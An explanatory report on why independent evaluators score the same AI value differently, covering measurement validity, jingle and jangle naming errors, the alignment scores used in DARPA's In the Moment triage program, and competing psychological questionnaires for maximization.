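# When Independent Evaluators Measure the Same Value Differently

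## What does it mean to score an AI on a value?

Companies, universities and government programs test AI systems for values as well as skills, and the result is usually a number. A chatbot might score 88 out of 100 for fairness. A program that advises on medical decisions might get a score for maximization, the tendency to hold out for the best option when a good one is already available. In this report, an attribute is the value or decision tendency being tested, and an evaluator is a group that designs or runs its own test of an attribute and reports a score. Two evaluators can test the same system for the same attribute and publish different numbers. A developer choosing between systems, or deciding whether a change in training helped, then needs to know what the difference means.

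An evaluator has to infer a system's fairness from what people can observe, mostly the text the system writes or the options it picks. *A Shared Standard for Valid Measurement of Generative AI Systems' Capabilities* (Chouldechova, Atalla and colleagues, 2024) describes every task of this sort as measuring some amount of a concept in instances from a population. An evaluator of fairness still has to specify these terms. The amount could be a count or an average, the instances could be single answers or whole conversations, and people dispute the concept itself. *Rigor in AI* (2025) lists "value alignment" and "human-likeness" among the terms that have competing definitions and that AI researchers often leave poorly specified.

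### From a word to a number

Political scientists ran into the same problem when they tried to score countries on democracy. Adcock and Collier (2001), in *Measurement Validity*, separated four levels. The first is the background concept, meaning everything that people understand by a word. A researcher narrows this to the second level, a systematized concept, which is normally an explicit definition. The third level is a scoring procedure based on that definition, and the fourth is the scores it produces for particular cases. Some words, such as "triangle", need hardly any narrowing because everyone means the same thing by them. Democracy and fairness each have several defensible definitions, so the researcher has to pick one.

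*Position* (Wallach, Desai and colleagues, 2025) applies the four levels to AI and traces one concept, text that demeans social groups, through each level. This concept is only part of what people mean by fairness in a chatbot, but it is concrete enough to show the steps.

The background concept covers every social group and every way of belittling one. In the worked example, the evaluator settles on women, people over 40 and people with disabilities, and starts with a rough definition: text that dehumanizes or offends these groups or threatens their dignity. The evaluator can't yet count instances of such text, so they turn to sociolinguistics and social psychology for patterns that mark it, such as likening a group to an animal, an object or a disease. Another evaluator could already have made different choices. Wallach and colleagues point out that this list of patterns omits common slurs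 and the subtler habit of calling disabled people "inspirational". If a second evaluator adds both, a chatbot that uses them gets a worse score for the same output.

Each pattern then becomes a count. Write n₁(x) for the number of times the first pattern occurs in an output x, n₂(x) for the second, and so on up to the last pattern, K. The amount of demeaning text in that output is

D(x) = n₁(x) + n₂(x) + … + n_K(x),

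and the total for a set of outputs is the sum of D(x) over the set.

The evaluator also needs outputs to score. Many tests get them from items, which are fixed questions, scenarios or tasks that every system has to answer. Others sample from a system's actual use, and the choice of sample depends on the test's purpose. An evaluator would sample ordinary use to learn what an ordinary user is likely to see, but might prefer outputs that hostile users have provoked if the goal is to help engineers build protections. The second sample will probably contain far more demeaning text. The scores from both samples can be correct for the populations they came from, and both may appear under the same heading.

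A person or an AI model has to apply the scoring rule to each output. Sociolinguists are good at recognizing the patterns, members of the groups know how it feels to be subjected to them, and crowdworkers cost less but may need more training. Raters also disagree with each other, which adds another source of error.

The last step is aggregating the scores, and two evaluators who have agreed on everything up to this point can still do it differently. In an invented case, two chatbots each produce 100 outputs. The first produces one answer with ten demeaning patterns, and the second produces eight answers with one pattern each. The first chatbot is worse by the total number of patterns (10 against 8), but the second is worse by the share of outputs with any demeaning text (8% against 1%). Together, the definition, items, scoring rule and aggregate make up the evaluator's operationalization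 of the attribute.

Many evaluators skip the explicit definition. Wallach and colleagues complain that AI researchers tend to go straight from the background concept to the test. Their examples include StereoSet and CrowS-Pairs, two widely used tests of stereotyping in language models. Both rely on crowdworkers, who were given only a high-level definition and so had to use their own ideas about, for example, whether a true generalization still counts as a stereotype. *Can We Trust AI Benchmarks?* (2025) describes a close analysis by Blodgett and colleagues of these two tests and two other fairness benchmarks (standard tests that many groups run), which found severe weaknesses in how all four define what they measure.

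The habit extends well beyond fairness. Bean and colleagues reviewed 445 benchmarks for language models. *The Benchmark Trap* (2026) reports that more than half of these used a contested definition or none, and *EvalSafetyGap* (2026) reports that only 16% came with uncertainty estimates or statistical tests for comparing results. The benchmarks date from 2018 to 2024, so current practice may be somewhat better.

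### Disagreement in level, in ranking and in direction

Suppose three evaluators, A, B and C, each score five systems for fairness on a scale from 0 to 100. The scores are invented, and each system's rank under that evaluator is in brackets.

| System | Evaluator A | Evaluator B | Evaluator C |
|---|---|---|---|
| P | 92 (1) | 95 (2) | 70 (4) |
| Q | 88 (2) | 97 (1) | 85 (1) |
| R | 85 (3) | 90 (4) | 62 (5) |
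| S | 80 (4) | 93 (3) | 81 (2) |
| T | 74 (5) | 88 (5) | 77 (3) |

The easiest disagreement to spot is that some evaluators give higher scores overall than others. System P gets 92 from A and 70 from C, and B's scores are on average nearly 18 points above C's. A gap like this may mean little, because if C scored every system twenty points lower, comparisons between systems would not change. It matters once there is a pass mark. If a system needs at least 80 for release, all five pass on B's scores, four on A's, and only Q and S on C's.

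Evaluators disagree in ranking when they put the systems in different orders. A developer who trusts A would choose P, while one who trusts B or C would choose Q. Statisticians use a correlation, a number between −1 and 1, to measure how well two sets of scores agree as a whole. On a graph of one evaluator's scores against the other's, the ordinary (Pearson) correlation is 1 when the points fall exactly on a rising straight line, −1 when they fall exactly on a descending one, and 0 when they show no straight-line trend. Adding twenty points to every score from one evaluator doesn't change the correlation, so two sets of scores can be highly correlated and still differ greatly in level.

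Rank correlation applies the same idea to places instead of points. Spearman's version, for n systems without ties, is

ρ = 1 − 6 × (sum of d²) / (n × (n² − 1)),

where d is the difference between a system's places in the two rankings. Between A and B, four systems differ by one place and T by none. The squares add up to 4, and ρ = 1 − 24/120 = 0.8. For B and C the squares add up to 10, which gives 0.5. For A and C they add up to 22, and the result is −0.1, so knowing A's order is practically no help in guessing C's.

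These coefficients measure agreement across the whole ranking, but a buyer mostly cares about the top. A and B rank different systems first even though they correlate at 0.8, while B and C rank the same system first with a correlation of only 0.5. Five systems are also too few to rule out chance. Two random rankings of five will correlate at 0.8 or higher about one time in fifteen, and at 0.5 or higher more than one time in five, so a comparison this small can suggest that two tests agree but can hardly establish it.

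Two tests disagree in direction when, after the same change to a system, one shows an improvement and the other a decline. This is probably the most awkward kind of disagreement for a developer. Suppose a company trains its chatbot to suppress text that a filter flags as demeaning, and the count of demeaning patterns falls. Wallach and colleagues warn that such suppression can also block answers people want, such as advice to members of the groups in question on writing about their own lives. An evaluator who scores fairness by whether every group gets equally useful help would then report that the system has become less fair. The table above cannot show this conflict because it includes only one version of each system. Detecting it requires scores from before and after the change, since two evaluators who rank the five systems identically could still disagree about whether the new version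 of Q is an improvement.

### One name for two things, two names for one

Psychologists have had names for the underlying confusion for about a century. *Detecting jingle and jangle fallacies by identifying consistencies and variabilities* (Hanfstingl, Oberleiter et al., 2024) recounts that Edward Thorndike described the error of giving different things the same name, now called the jingle fallacy, in 1904. In 1927, Truman Kelley added the jangle fallacy, the opposite error of giving one thing different names. His example was "intelligence" and "achievement".

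Jingle and jangle errors are both common in personality testing. Wulff and Mata (2025), in *Semantic embeddings reveal and address taxonomic incommensurability in psychological measurement*, used a language model to compare the wording of 459 personality scales with their labels. They found 340 candidate jingle pairs, which have matching or nearly matching labels but dissimilar content, and 164 candidate jangle pairs, which have dissimilar labels but much the same content. For example, one scale named "orderliness" concerns cleanliness (with an item about leaving a mess in one's room), while another concerns attachment to tradition (with an item about disliking routine). The totals depend on the cut-offs for similarity, which Wulff and Mata call arbitrary but principled. Only about 6% of the jingle candidates involved the same construct; most paired near-synonyms such as "friendliness" and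 "amiability". Merging labels removes jangle errors but tends to create jingle errors, and splitting labels does the reverse.

AI tests offer similar cases. *BenchBrowser* (2026), which describes a tool for searching benchmarks by topic, compares two items that both come up under "solving puzzles". In one, the system is given a row of coloured objects on a desk, including a purple puzzle, and has to count the objects to the right of the pencil that are not gold. In the other, a user who has never done a crossword asks for help with one. A model could be excellent at the counting but a poor tutor. If two benchmarks rank models differently on "puzzles", the reason may simply be that they test different skills.

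Fairness scores that disagree may point to a jingle error, but a jangle error can mislead a developer too. If one evaluator reports "fairness" and another reports "non-discrimination" using nearly the same items, two good scores look like two separate pieces of good news when they are closer to one. Jangle errors are easier to catch than jingle errors because standard statistical tools detect redundant measures. *Beyond redundancy* gives this as one reason psychologists have worried more about jangle errors and rather neglected jingle errors.

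### Whether anyone is wrong

Adcock and Collier discuss a researcher who objects to giving Mexico 5 out of 10 for democracy in the period before the long-dominant party lost the presidency in 2000. The researcher may mean that the indicator poorly captures the definition behind it, which is a complaint about measurement. Or the researcher may mean that the definition omits something that belongs to democracy, such as social and economic outcomes, which is a dispute about the concept that better scoring can't settle. Adcock and Collier want the two argued separately, and would test a measure only against the definition it is meant to capture.

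Suppose that, in the invented example, A defines fairness as giving the same answer whoever is asking, and C defines it as giving every group answers of equal use. System P could then be the best of the five systems by A's definition and fourth by C's, without either evaluator having made a mistake. Wulff and Mata (2025), in *Escaping the Jingle-Jangle Jungle*, accept that different constructs in psychology can serve different and legitimate purposes. Problems arise when someone uses a score to make a claim it doesn't support. Salaudeen, Reuel and colleagues (2025), in *Measurement to Meaning*, give the example of a system that solves olympiad mathematics problems accurately. This result is reasonable evidence that the system can also do textbook linear algebra, but weak evidence that it reasons like a human expert. Similarly, P can score 92 on A's items and 70 on C's, but the claim that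 P is the fairest system needs much more support than either evaluator has supplied.

Some definitions are still better than others. Adcock and Collier stress that common usage limits what a researcher can plausibly call democracy. It likewise limits what an evaluator can call fairness. Evaluators can also fail to measure what their own definitions include. Adcock and Collier cite Pamela Paxton's work on scholars whose definitions of democracy included universal suffrage but whose indicators considered only whether men could vote. When Paxton took women's suffrage into account, the findings changed substantially. If an evaluator says a fairness test covers disabled people but includes no items about them, the test has the same defect, whatever other evaluators report.

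Agreement between two indicators does not prove that they are valid, since they can correlate because both track some third thing. For disagreement, Wallach and colleagues offer the rule of thumb that if two tests use the same explicit definition, dissimilar scores point to a fault in the procedure of at least one of them. If the definitions differ or were never written down, the fault could lie in the definitions, the procedures or both, and a developer cannot tell which from a correlation of −0.1.

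## How did DARPA's In the Moment program score alignment to an attribute?

In March 2022 the US Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency (DARPA) asked for proposals for a program called In the Moment. It would pay teams to quantify decision tendencies such as maximization and test whether the numbers predict whom people trust. The setting was battlefield triage, where a medic with too little time and too few supplies has to choose whom to treat first. According to the call for proposals, *In the Moment (ITM)* (2022), trusted experts often disagree about these decisions and no right answer exists. An AI's triage decisions therefore can't be scored against labels that nearly everyone accepts, as an image-recognition system's output can. DARPA proposed instead to compare them with the decisions of people whom the military already trusts. If the AI shared those people's attributes, others might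 be willing to let it decide without supervision.

### Who does what

DARPA's *Developing Trustworthy AI to Inform Decisions When Every Moment Counts* (2023) lists the program's teams. Raytheon BBN Technologies (BBN) and Soar Technology (SoarTech) characterize human decision-makers, Kitware and Parallax Advanced Research build the AI decision-makers, and CACI International runs the evaluation. DARPA barred the evaluator from also doing either of the other two jobs. Two other institutions advise on policy and ethics.

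Despite CACI's title, BBN and SoarTech are the evaluators whose scores could disagree. Each had to choose a theory of decision-making, define a set of attributes from it, write scenarios that bring out those attributes, and devise an alignment score, which would normally run from 0 (no alignment) to 1. CACI's main task is to find out whether the scores predict trust and delegation. The builders took the attributes as given. In *Aligning to Human Decision-Makers in Military Medical Triage*, Molineaux, Weber and colleagues thank BBN and SoarTech for the profile detection functions and datasets in their experiments, and CACI for the triage simulation.

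DARPA also set preliminary targets before anyone had collected data. It wanted triage professionals to prefer an aligned AI to an unaligned baseline 60% of the time in the program's first phase and 85% in the second (80% in one part of the call). It wanted the alignment score to have an intraclass correlation, a measure related to Pearson's coefficient, of 0.3 with people's trust ratings in the first phase and 0.5 in the second.

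### The changing list of attributes

Fairness was one of the program's early attributes. *Language Models are Alignable Decision-Makers* (Hu, Ray and colleagues, 2024), a paper from Kitware, BBN and Kairos Research, presents 62 triage scenarios written by cognitive scientists, in which each answer marks a high or low level of some attribute. Fairness here means treating people the same way regardless of group membership, identity or prior actions. Moral desert, another attribute in the set, means favouring patients with more moral merit, such as someone hurt while helping others. The two conflict when a medic treats a bomber's victim ahead of the bomber because of what the bomber did, which shows high moral desert but low fairness.

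*Modeling Human Decision Attributes to Enhance AI Trustworthiness* (Cohn, Bixler and colleagues, 2025) reports that SoarTech's first study used willingness to deny care, priority for quality of life and priority for the mission. A later internal test used maximization, orthodoxy and sacred values. SoarTech then settled on two attributes because they are salient in triage. Volume of life is the priority a medic gives to saving as many people as possible, and quality of life is the priority the medic gives to patients likely to function well afterwards.

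By 2025 Kitware was testing its AI on a mixed list. Adams, Veenhuis and colleagues (2025), in *Large Language Model Regression for Fine-grained and Aligned Decision-Making in Medical Triage*, used moral judgment, ingroup bias, quality of life and "value of life". The most recent list comes from the evaluation team. McVay, de Visser and colleagues, in *Context-specific Pluralistic AI Alignment in Military Medical Decision Making*, give four attributes:

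- merit focus, the extent to which someone prioritizes patients by their moral responsibility for the situation
- affiliation focus, the extent to which someone prioritizes patients by their association with the medic's own military unit
- personal safety, the priority someone gives to their own safety when triage is dangerous
- search or stay, the extent to which someone looks for more casualties instead of treating the current ones.

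| Work | Organizations | Attributes |
|---|---|---|
| Hu and colleagues | Kitware, BBN, Kairos Research | protocol focus, fairness, risk aversion, continuing care, moral desert, utilitarianism |
| Cohn and colleagues, first study | SoarTech | denial of care, quality of life, mission |
| Cohn and colleagues, internal test | SoarTech | maximization, orthodoxy, sacred values |
| Cohn and colleagues, later studies | SoarTech | volume of life, quality of life |
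| Adams and colleagues | Kitware | moral judgment, ingroup bias, quality of life, value of life |
| McVay and colleagues | CACI, with BBN, Kairos Research and Kitware | merit focus, affiliation focus, personal safety, search or stay |

Some of this narrowing is only renaming. Merit focus has a definition identical to that of moral judgment in Adams and colleagues, and both closely resemble moral desert. Search or stay is roughly the reverse of continuing care. Fairness seems to have split into two attributes. The 2024 definition ruled out favouring patients for their group or their past actions, and the later list scores those preferences separately, as affiliation focus and merit focus. This is arguably an improvement, because a medic who ignores unit membership but punishes bombers now gets a score for each preference instead of a single fairness score that blurs them.

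SoarTech's volume of life is also a small jangle error, because its three names could be read as three attributes when there is probably only one. Cohn and colleagues expand "VoL" as "volume of life" in one place and "value of life" in another. Kitware uses "value of life" with nearly the same definition. The British Defence Science and Technology Laboratory (Dstl) ran a trial with the program's methods in October 2025, and Dstl's *Military medics trial AI for the battlefield* lists "quantity of life" beside merit focus, affiliation focus and quality of life.

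### SoarTech's score, step by step

SoarTech starts with items, which the program calls probes. In one of its ten volume-of-life probes, a medic faces two casualties and picks one of five courses of action. Each action has a value for the attribute, which is high for choosing the more survivable patient and low for choosing the more critical one. In the first study, subject matter experts assigned these values. People and AI systems answer the same probes.

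A set of answers becomes a list of numbers, and SoarTech turns the list into a curve. Its reason is that an average hides how consistent someone is. Two medics may average 0.5, one by always taking the middle course and the other by swinging between extremes. The method, kernel density estimation, places a small bump over each answer and adds the bumps together. For n answers x₁ to xₙ, the height of the curve at x is

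f(x) = (1 / nh) × [K((x − x₁)/h) + … + K((x − xₙ)/h)],

where K is the shape of the bump and h its width. Cohn and colleagues estimated that an accurate profile needs 30 to 50 probes per person per scenario. They used far fewer and relied on the smoothing to fill the gaps. Smoothing makes a short list of answers easier to compare with another, but it can't add information about how the person would have answered the missing probes.

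The last step compares the person's curve with the AI's by the Jensen-Shannon divergence. *Bootstrap Methods for the Empirical Study of Decision-Making and Information Flows* (2013) explains this quantity through a guessing game. Someone draws a single value from one of two distributions, and an observer has to work out which distribution it came from. The divergence is the amount by which that one value reduces the observer's uncertainty. If the two sources are equally likely and the logarithms are to base two, it runs from 0, when the distributions are identical, to 1, when they don't overlap at all. For distributions p and q over a few separate values, with m as their average,

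JSD = ½ × sum of p log₂(p/m) + ½ × sum of q log₂(q/m).

An alignment score on which 1 is best has to reverse this. The simplest way is 1 − JSD, which the examples below use.

Suppose a human always scores 0.5 on a scale of 0, 0.5 and 1, while an AI scores 0 on half the probes and 1 on the other half. As shares of the three values, p is (0, 1, 0) and q is (½, 0, ½), so m is (¼, ½, ¼). Each half of the formula is ½ × log₂ 2 = ½, so the divergence is 1 and the alignment score is 0. An observer could tell from any single score whether it came from the human or the AI. But both averages are 0.5, so a score that compares averages would be a perfect 1.

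Smoothing changes the alignment score a great deal, even though the human's and the AI's decisions stay the same. Suppose the bumps are wide enough to move a tenth of each answer's weight to each neighbouring value (an answer at the end of the scale has only one neighbour and keeps the rest). The human's distribution becomes (0.1, 0.8, 0.1) and the AI's (0.45, 0.1, 0.45), and the score rises from 0 to about 0.60. If a quarter of the weight moves to each neighbour, the score is about 0.95. Few readers of a result would think to ask about the width of the bump, but with a dozen probes or fewer it could affect the score as much as anything the AI does.

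### Other ways to compare a person with an AI

BBN's own rule is less clear. McVay and colleagues, whose co-authors include BBN's Alice Leung, describe their alignment score only as the relationship between a person's decisions on the attribute assessment and the AI decisions presented to that person. The closest published formula from BBN is the accuracy measure that Leung and her co-authors used in the 2024 dataset, but BBN may have used a different rule in the program's evaluations.

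That measure sets a target of either "high" or "low" and needs no curve. An answer counts as 1 if it is the one labelled for that target and 0 otherwise, and the score is the share of correct answers. Hu and colleagues average within each attribute first and then across attributes, so the six fairness scenarios count as much as the 21 on utilitarianism. Their best system used a version of Llama 2, an open model, with prompts that described the target and a vote over repeated answers. It scored 83.0% for high targets and 86.4% for low ones, compared with about 50% for both before alignment. The measure is transparent, but it can't represent a target in the middle, such as a medic who usually takes the middle course.

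Kitware used a third rule in 2025. Adams and colleagues give each choice a value from 0 to 100, have a language model predict those values, and select the choice whose predicted value is closest to the target. They then compare the average value of the AI's choices with the target. With values rescaled to run from 0 to 1, the rule is

alignment = 1 − |average value of the AI's choices − target|.

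(Adams and colleagues print the formula without the absolute-value bars, but then an AI that fell short of its target would score above 1.) By this measure, their aligned system improved on the baseline by 31% on average.

There is a good reason to average scores across probes, because some probes have no middle option. In one scenario from Adams and colleagues, treating a soldier from the medic's own unit has an ingroup-bias value of 100 and treating an enemy has a value of 10, so nobody can score 50 on that probe. If every probe were like it, a person with a target of 50 would have to pick their own soldier about 44% of the time, and so would an AI that matched them. The human who always scores 0.5, whose case makes averaging look careless, can only exist in a test with middle options, such as SoarTech's probes with five courses of action.

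Smith, Bedoya and colleagues (2025) took the most literal approach in a pilot study in the same program, *AI Trust and Alignment in High-Stakes Decision-Making Environments*, which showed participants AI decisions that either matched or didn't match their own choices. The table applies three of these rules to invented cases on the three-value scale. The distribution-based column uses 1 − JSD without smoothing, and the last column gives the share of probes on which the AI's value equals the human's.

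| Human's values | AI's values | Mean-based | Distribution-based | Same value on each probe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| always 0.5 | 0 and 1 equally often | 1 | 0 | 0% |
| always 0.5 | always 1 | 0.5 | 0 | 0% |
| always 0.5 | 0, 0.5 and 1 equally often | 1 | 0.54 | 33% |
| 1 on half the probes, 0 on the rest | the reverse on every probe | 1 | 1 | 0% |

The top two rows show a weakness of the distribution-based rule. Without smoothing, an AI whose values don't overlap with the human's at all scores 0, whether they are near or far away. Smoothing gives some credit for being close, but the score then depends again on the chosen width.

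Both summary rules do worse in the bottom row, where the AI makes the opposite decision every time and still gets full marks because its values have the same average and spread as the human's. In its call, DARPA asks for an AI that shows the same attributes as the trusted humans in the same contexts. Neither rule can test for that unless the evaluator applies it separately to each kind of context, which leaves even fewer probes per comparison.

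### From single numbers to trust

SoarTech changed its scoring over time. Its first study had ten participants, both medical professionals and laypeople, whose answers clustered into distinct styles. This suggested that people differ on these attributes in ways a test can detect.

The internal test with maximization, orthodoxy and sacred values compared two kinds of target. Cohn and colleagues report that when the target was a single number, alignment scores clustered between about 0.3 and 0.5, even for AI decisions the team had designed to be ideally aligned. The scores were more spread out when the target was a curve. Cohn and colleagues don't give the formula behind the clustered scores, but it was probably not a plain comparison of averages, which should have given the ideal decisions scores near 1. The third row of the table suggests a possible explanation. If an evaluator treats a single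 number as a distribution with all its weight at one point, any AI whose answers vary will score lower, even if it varies exactly as the human does.

SoarTech adopted curves for all later work. The wider range was a reason to adopt them, but it didn't prove that the new scores were more accurate, since adding random noise would also widen the range. Testing their accuracy would require checking whether they predicted something.

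In the dry run, the first attempt, 32 military medics, emergency physicians, nurses and paramedics worked through text and virtual-reality scenarios, then rated decision-makers without knowing which were AI. Alignment did not significantly predict trust for either volume of life or quality of life. Cohn and colleagues attribute this to having too few probes per attribute (about 12) for detailed curves, AI systems trained on too narrow a range of behaviour, and scenarios that participants often found unclear.

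For the next study, the team added a standard injury-severity score to each casualty, showed participants the options that the AI had rejected, and tried a new way of estimating curves from few answers. It also cut each scenario to six probes, even though having too few had already been a problem. Cohn and colleagues justify the cut by saying that the scenarios were clearer. This time alignment predicted trust and delegation for volume of life, but the results for quality of life remained weak or inconsistent. Because so much had changed at once, it is impossible to tell which change helped. The scoring may have contributed little to the gain, since clearer scenarios could make people's choices more consistent under any scoring rule.

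### Population calibration

The values behind the curves had come from experts, who decided how much quality of life or volume of life each answer expressed. SoarTech then replaced those values using population calibration, in which a separate group of people answers two sets of probes that include simple trade-offs and realistic triage scenarios. SoarTech uses their answers to estimate how likely people at each level of the attribute are to make each choice. It then infers the level of a new person or AI from how well their whole pattern of choices fits each level.

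An invented example shows what this can change. Suppose that on one probe 80% of people with a high priority for quality of life choose option A, against 30% of those with a low priority. On another, the figures are 60% and 50%. An expert who read the options might give A the same high value on both probes. With calibration, the first choice of A multiplies the odds of "high" over "low" by 8/3, and the second by only 6/5. The second probe looked like a test of quality of life but turned out to tell people apart rather badly, so it counts for less. (SoarTech's published account does not specify its calculation, which need not multiply odds in this way.)

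When the team rescored the responses from Study 3 by this method, alignment predicted trust and delegation for both attributes. The participants, AI decisions and trust ratings were the same. The team had changed only how it operationalized quality of life, and this changed the conclusion about whether alignment on that attribute matters to people. One evaluator reached both conclusions under the same label, and two evaluators could easily have disagreed in the same way.

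SoarTech developed the calibration method because quality of life had underperformed, then tried it on the same data, which weakens the result for quality of life. A team that keeps revising a score until it predicts the outcome will eventually succeed by luck. If the score has no real relationship to the outcome, two independent attempts at the usual 5% threshold have about a 10% chance of at least one false success, and five have about a 23% chance. Attempts on the same data are not independent, so these figures overstate the risk somewhat. Cohn and colleagues report two scorings of this study and don't say whether they tried others.

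SoarTech's calibration can be justified without the trust ratings, because experts can be wrong about what a choice reveals. According to Cohn and colleagues, the method also learns from the calibration group's decisions, not from anyone's trust in an AI, so it could not simply be fitted to the ratings. And DARPA had asked for an alignment score designed to correlate with trust, so revising the score with that aim was part of the job. The finding for volume of life is better supported, because it appeared before the rescoring.

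The rescoring is still not a test, but it would become one if SoarTech fixed the calibrated score in advance and applied it to new participants. DARPA's call also suggests a check that doesn't need trust ratings, in which a person or a simple program follows a script that exhibits a chosen attribute and evaluators see whether the alignment score reflects it. Even if the correlation were replicated, a third factor could explain it, such as some other way in which the AI resembles the person, and this check would help rule that out.

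### The military sample

A later study used new participants but tested other attributes. McVay and colleagues recruited 75 people from the Virginia Air National Guard and the Army's 25th Infantry Division, most of them combat medics, and report results for 64. Each participant completed an assessment of the four attributes. They then saw decisions from an AI set to a target close to their own profile, an AI set to a distant target, and a baseline AI with no target, and rated their trust in each.

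Alignment predicted trust, with a correlation of 0.22 for single attributes (p = .002) and 0.23 for several at once (p < .001). When participants had to choose between the aligned AI and the baseline, they chose the aligned one 85% of the time.

The 85% equals the delegation target that DARPA set in 2022 for the second phase. Kitware's *Ethical, Explainable AI in Action* dates the start of that phase to April 2025. The correlation of 0.22 is below even the first-phase target of 0.3, though Pearson's and the intraclass coefficient are not strictly comparable. Alignment accounts for only about 5% of the variation in trust ratings, even though the researchers deliberately showed each person AI systems from opposite ends of the range, which should have strengthened the correlation. The two results probably differ partly because some people rate everything more generously than others do, which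 adds noise to the ratings but does not affect a choice between two systems.

If the true correlation is about 0.22, the failed dry run is less surprising. With 32 people giving one rating each, a standard test would detect a correlation of this size less than a quarter of the time. Participants in the dry run gave several ratings, which improves the chance of detection, but the study was still small for an effect of this size. Smith and colleagues also found a positive relationship in the civilian pilot. Among 263 people without medical training, an AI that made the participant's own choices had 1.87 times the odds of a higher trust rating (p = .02).

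The case that people prefer an AI that decides as they do is therefore fairly good, and it doesn't depend on SoarTech's rescoring. The military sample is not a replication of that rescoring, because its four attributes don't include quality of life or volume of life, and McVay and colleagues don't mention population calibration.

McVay and colleagues also report that the attribute assessment predicted behaviour in a more open virtual-reality exercise, including whom participants treated first and whom they evacuated. This is in some ways better evidence about the attributes than the trust ratings are. If a medic's merit focus in written questions carries over to how the same medic acts when moving freely among casualties, the written test measures more than a habit of answering written questions.

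### Two evaluators, but no shared attribute

The published results of In the Moment include no case in which both evaluation teams, BBN and SoarTech, scored the same attribute on the same AI systems, so they don't show how far the teams agree about an attribute. The program could have made this comparison, because it had two independent evaluators, a common application and AI systems that could take either team's targets.

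Such a case was unlikely because DARPA asked each characterization team to define and justify its own attributes. Kitware's software also kept the teams' work separate, and its documentation, *ALIGN System*, lists separate runs for "ADEPT" and SoarTech evaluation scenarios. ADEPT is presumably BBN's, since the program had only two characterization teams. An example command in the documentation aligns a system to high maximization on SoarTech's desert, jungle, submarine and urban scenarios, while fairness appears in the dataset that BBN helped write. Adams and colleagues scored attributes from both lines of work with one rule, which removes a difference between the evaluators but doesn't make them measure the same thing.

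So the program allows a comparison of scoring rules, but it does not have every evaluator measure every attribute, which makes its own results harder to interpret. Alignment on quality of life did not predict trust in Study 3, while alignment on merit focus and the other three attributes, taken together, predicted it in the military sample. Medics may care less whether an AI shares their views on quality of life, or SoarTech's probes for it may have been poor, as the need for recalibration suggests. CACI could have helped distinguish these explanations by giving the same medics and AI systems both SoarTech's quality-of-life probes and a second set written by BBN. Weak results on both sets would have pointed to the attribute, while a weak result on SoarTech's set alone would have pointed to its probes.

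## What can evaluators mean by maximization and by fairness?

Psychologists have tried to measure maximization in people for more than twenty years, and they still disagree about what it is. The idea comes from the economist Herbert Simon, who in the 1950s criticized the theory that people choose the best of all their options. Simon thought people have too many options and too little capacity to compare them, so they satisfice, which means they take the first option they find that meets their standards. A maximizer would keep looking for a better one.

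For Simon this was a contrast between real people and economic theory. Misuraca and Fasolo (2017), in *Maximizing versus satisficing in the digital age*, point out that maximizing began as a property of models. It became a human trait only in 2002, when the psychologist Barry Schwartz and colleagues published a questionnaire called the Maximization Scale. By 2016 psychologists had published 11 such questionnaires. Cheek and Schwartz (2016), in *On the meaning and measurement of maximization*, reviewed all of them and found several conflicting definitions. (This is the same Schwartz, so the review isn't neutral, though it also criticizes the 2002 scale.)

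### Four questionnaires for one trait

The Maximization Scale asks people how far they agree with 13 statements about having high standards, searching through alternatives, and finding decisions hard. Diab, Gillespie and Highhouse thought the definition of maximizing should not include difficulty. In *Are maximizers really unhappy?* (2008), they kept the three items on high standards and added six of their own to form the Maximizing Tendency Scale.

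*The Maximization Inventory* (Turner, Rim and colleagues, 2012) did almost the opposite. It dropped high standards and has 24 items on searching and difficulty, plus ten on satisficing. Later that year, *An item response theory and factor analytic examination of two prominent maximizing tendency scales* (Weinhardt, Morse and colleagues, 2012) cut the Maximizing Tendency Scale from nine items to six. Two of the three items it removed were about considering every option, which left items about standards.

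| Questionnaire | What counts as maximizing | Sample item |
|---|---|---|
| Maximization Scale (13 items) | wanting the best, searching, finding decisions hard | "I often find it difficult to shop for a gift for a friend." |
| Maximizing Tendency Scale (9 items) | wanting the best, with some searching | "I will wait for the best option, no matter how long it takes." |
| Maximization Inventory (24 items, plus 10 on satisficing) | searching, finding decisions hard | "I take time to read the whole menu when dining out." |
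| Revised Maximizing Tendency Scale (6 items) | wanting the best | "I never settle." |

The bottom two questionnaires have the same label but no components in common. For example, someone who insists on the best restaurant in town but orders the first dish on its menu could score high on one and low on the other.

A low maximizing score is also hard to interpret because it may not indicate satisficing, though researchers had usually assumed it did. If they were right, Turner and colleagues' satisficing items should correlate strongly and negatively with the older maximizing scales. The correlations were slightly positive, at 0.12 with the Maximization Scale and 0.24 with the Maximizing Tendency Scale. Turner and colleagues concluded that satisficing is a separate trait, but their choice of items may partly explain the result. Cheek and Schwartz reasonably take one item, "I accept that life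 often has uncertainty", as a sign of tolerance for uncertainty, and a committed maximizer could agree with it.

### How far the questionnaires agree

Rim, Turner and colleagues (2011), in *Studies of the dimensionality, correlates, and meaning of measures of the maximizing tendency*, gave the Maximization Scale and the Maximizing Tendency Scale to 796 students and found a correlation of 0.50. Weinhardt and colleagues found a correlation of 0.31 among 948 students. Even these figures overstate how well the two scales agree, because three items appear in both. In Rim and colleagues' data, those three items, which form one part of the Maximization Scale, correlated at 0.89 with the Maximizing Tendency Scale. The part on searching correlated with it at 0.29 and the part on difficulty at 0.08.

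The scales also lead to different conclusions about what maximizers are like. Weinhardt and colleagues correlated both with other measures in the same students:

| Other measure | Maximization Scale | Maximizing Tendency Scale |
|---|---|---|
| Regret | 0.35 | 0.09 |
| Indecisiveness | 0.30 | −0.19 |
| Depression | 0.15 | −0.12 |
| Happiness | −0.08 | 0.23 |
| Life satisfaction | −0.05 | 0.30 |

A researcher who saw only the left-hand column of results would report that maximizers are indecisive and somewhat more depressed than other people, while one who saw only the right-hand column would report that they are fairly decisive and content. Most of these correlations are small, but the change of sign is hard to explain if the two scales measure the same trait with different amounts of error. Weinhardt and colleagues concluded that the scales measure two different traits.

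Questionnaires only record what people report about themselves, so Rim and colleagues also watched people search. They showed students two decks of cards on a screen and let them draw as many sample cards as they liked before choosing which deck to play for points. They reasoned that a maximizer would draw more cards. Students who scored high on searching drew more (a correlation of 0.32), and so did those who found decisions difficult (0.28). High standards (0.09) and the Maximizing Tendency Scale (−0.05) had no significant relationship with the number of draws. Rim and colleagues therefore argued that high standards don't belong in the definition of maximization.

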